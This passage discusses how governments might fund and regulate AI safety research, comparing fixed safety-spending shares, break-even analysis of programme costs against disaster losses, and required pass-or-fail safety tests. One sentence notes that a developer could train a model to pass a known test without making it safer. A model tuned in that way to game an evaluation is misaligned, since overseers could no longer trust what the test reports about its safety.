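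Gan's model gives some support to fixed shares, because committing to a constant share before anyone knows how effective safety research is works almost as well as choosing the share later. This doesn't hold if safety work also makes models more capable, which is a real possibility. Gan also finds that a developer should do more of its safety research early, relative to the computing it gives customers, because early knowledge reduces the danger for longer. A developer that starts at 5% and plans to reach 25% later would be doing the opposite.

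### Break-even analysis of a research programme

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate how well a programme would work. It asks how well the programme would have to work to be worth its cost:

required fall in the chance of a disaster = cost of the programme ÷ loss from the disaster

Researchers have used this method to test whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Realitätsprüfung einer großen nationalen F&E-Investition in KI-Vertrauenswürdigkeit, Sicherheit und Schutz* (2026).

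Under the formula, the larger the potential loss, the less a programme has to reduce its probability to justify the programme's cost. A hypothetical $10 billion programme would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion loss by 10 percentage points. For a $10 trillion loss, 0.1 points would be enough. If the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would have to lower the chance by only 1 in 340,000.

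Such a small break-even figure can make almost any programme look worthwhile, but under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 900,000, which is too little to justify the cost. The same spending would be justified if the risk were 5%, because it would then lower the risk by about 1 in 180,000. Break-even analysis shows what supporters of a programme need to demonstrate, but someone still has to judge whether the research could achieve it.

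### Required outcomes

A regulator could also set a safety result and let the company decide how much to spend to achieve it. The rule might require a model to pass certain tests before release, or limit the estimated chance that it causes a serious accident. Some developers already set such requirements internally. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use.

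Suppose one developer spends 35% of its research budget on safety and its model fails a test of whether it would help hackers, while another spends 8% and its model passes. Under a one-third spending target, the first developer would comply and the second would be penalised. Requiring models to pass the test would block the first model and allow the second, and it would give both developers a reason to find cheaper ways to make models safe. Spending was also a poor guide to results at the Texas City refinery.

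Required outcomes work only if the tests predict harm. A developer could train its model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations. Testing alone also cannot confirm very strict limits. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure. Regulators would have to rely partly on evidence about how the model works, and that evidence is still limited.

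Someone also has to choose the limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces accepted risk limits to early studies of nuclear systems. It argues that governments haven't agreed on equivalent limits for AI and that the public should have a say. A developer such as OpenAI can currently set its own limit and decide whether its model is within it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a limit can stop a release, but a company under more financial pressure could loosen it.

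Until good tests exist, spending targets have an advantage over pass-or-fail rules, because a company can fund research before anyone knows how to measure the result. Pass-or-fail rules also give a company little reason to pay for discoveries that would help its competitors as much as itself. Governments could therefore require developers to contribute to shared safety research and require each model to pass the best available tests. The size of the contribution would depend on which experiments researchers need and what they cost, and a drug company's budget is little guide to either.
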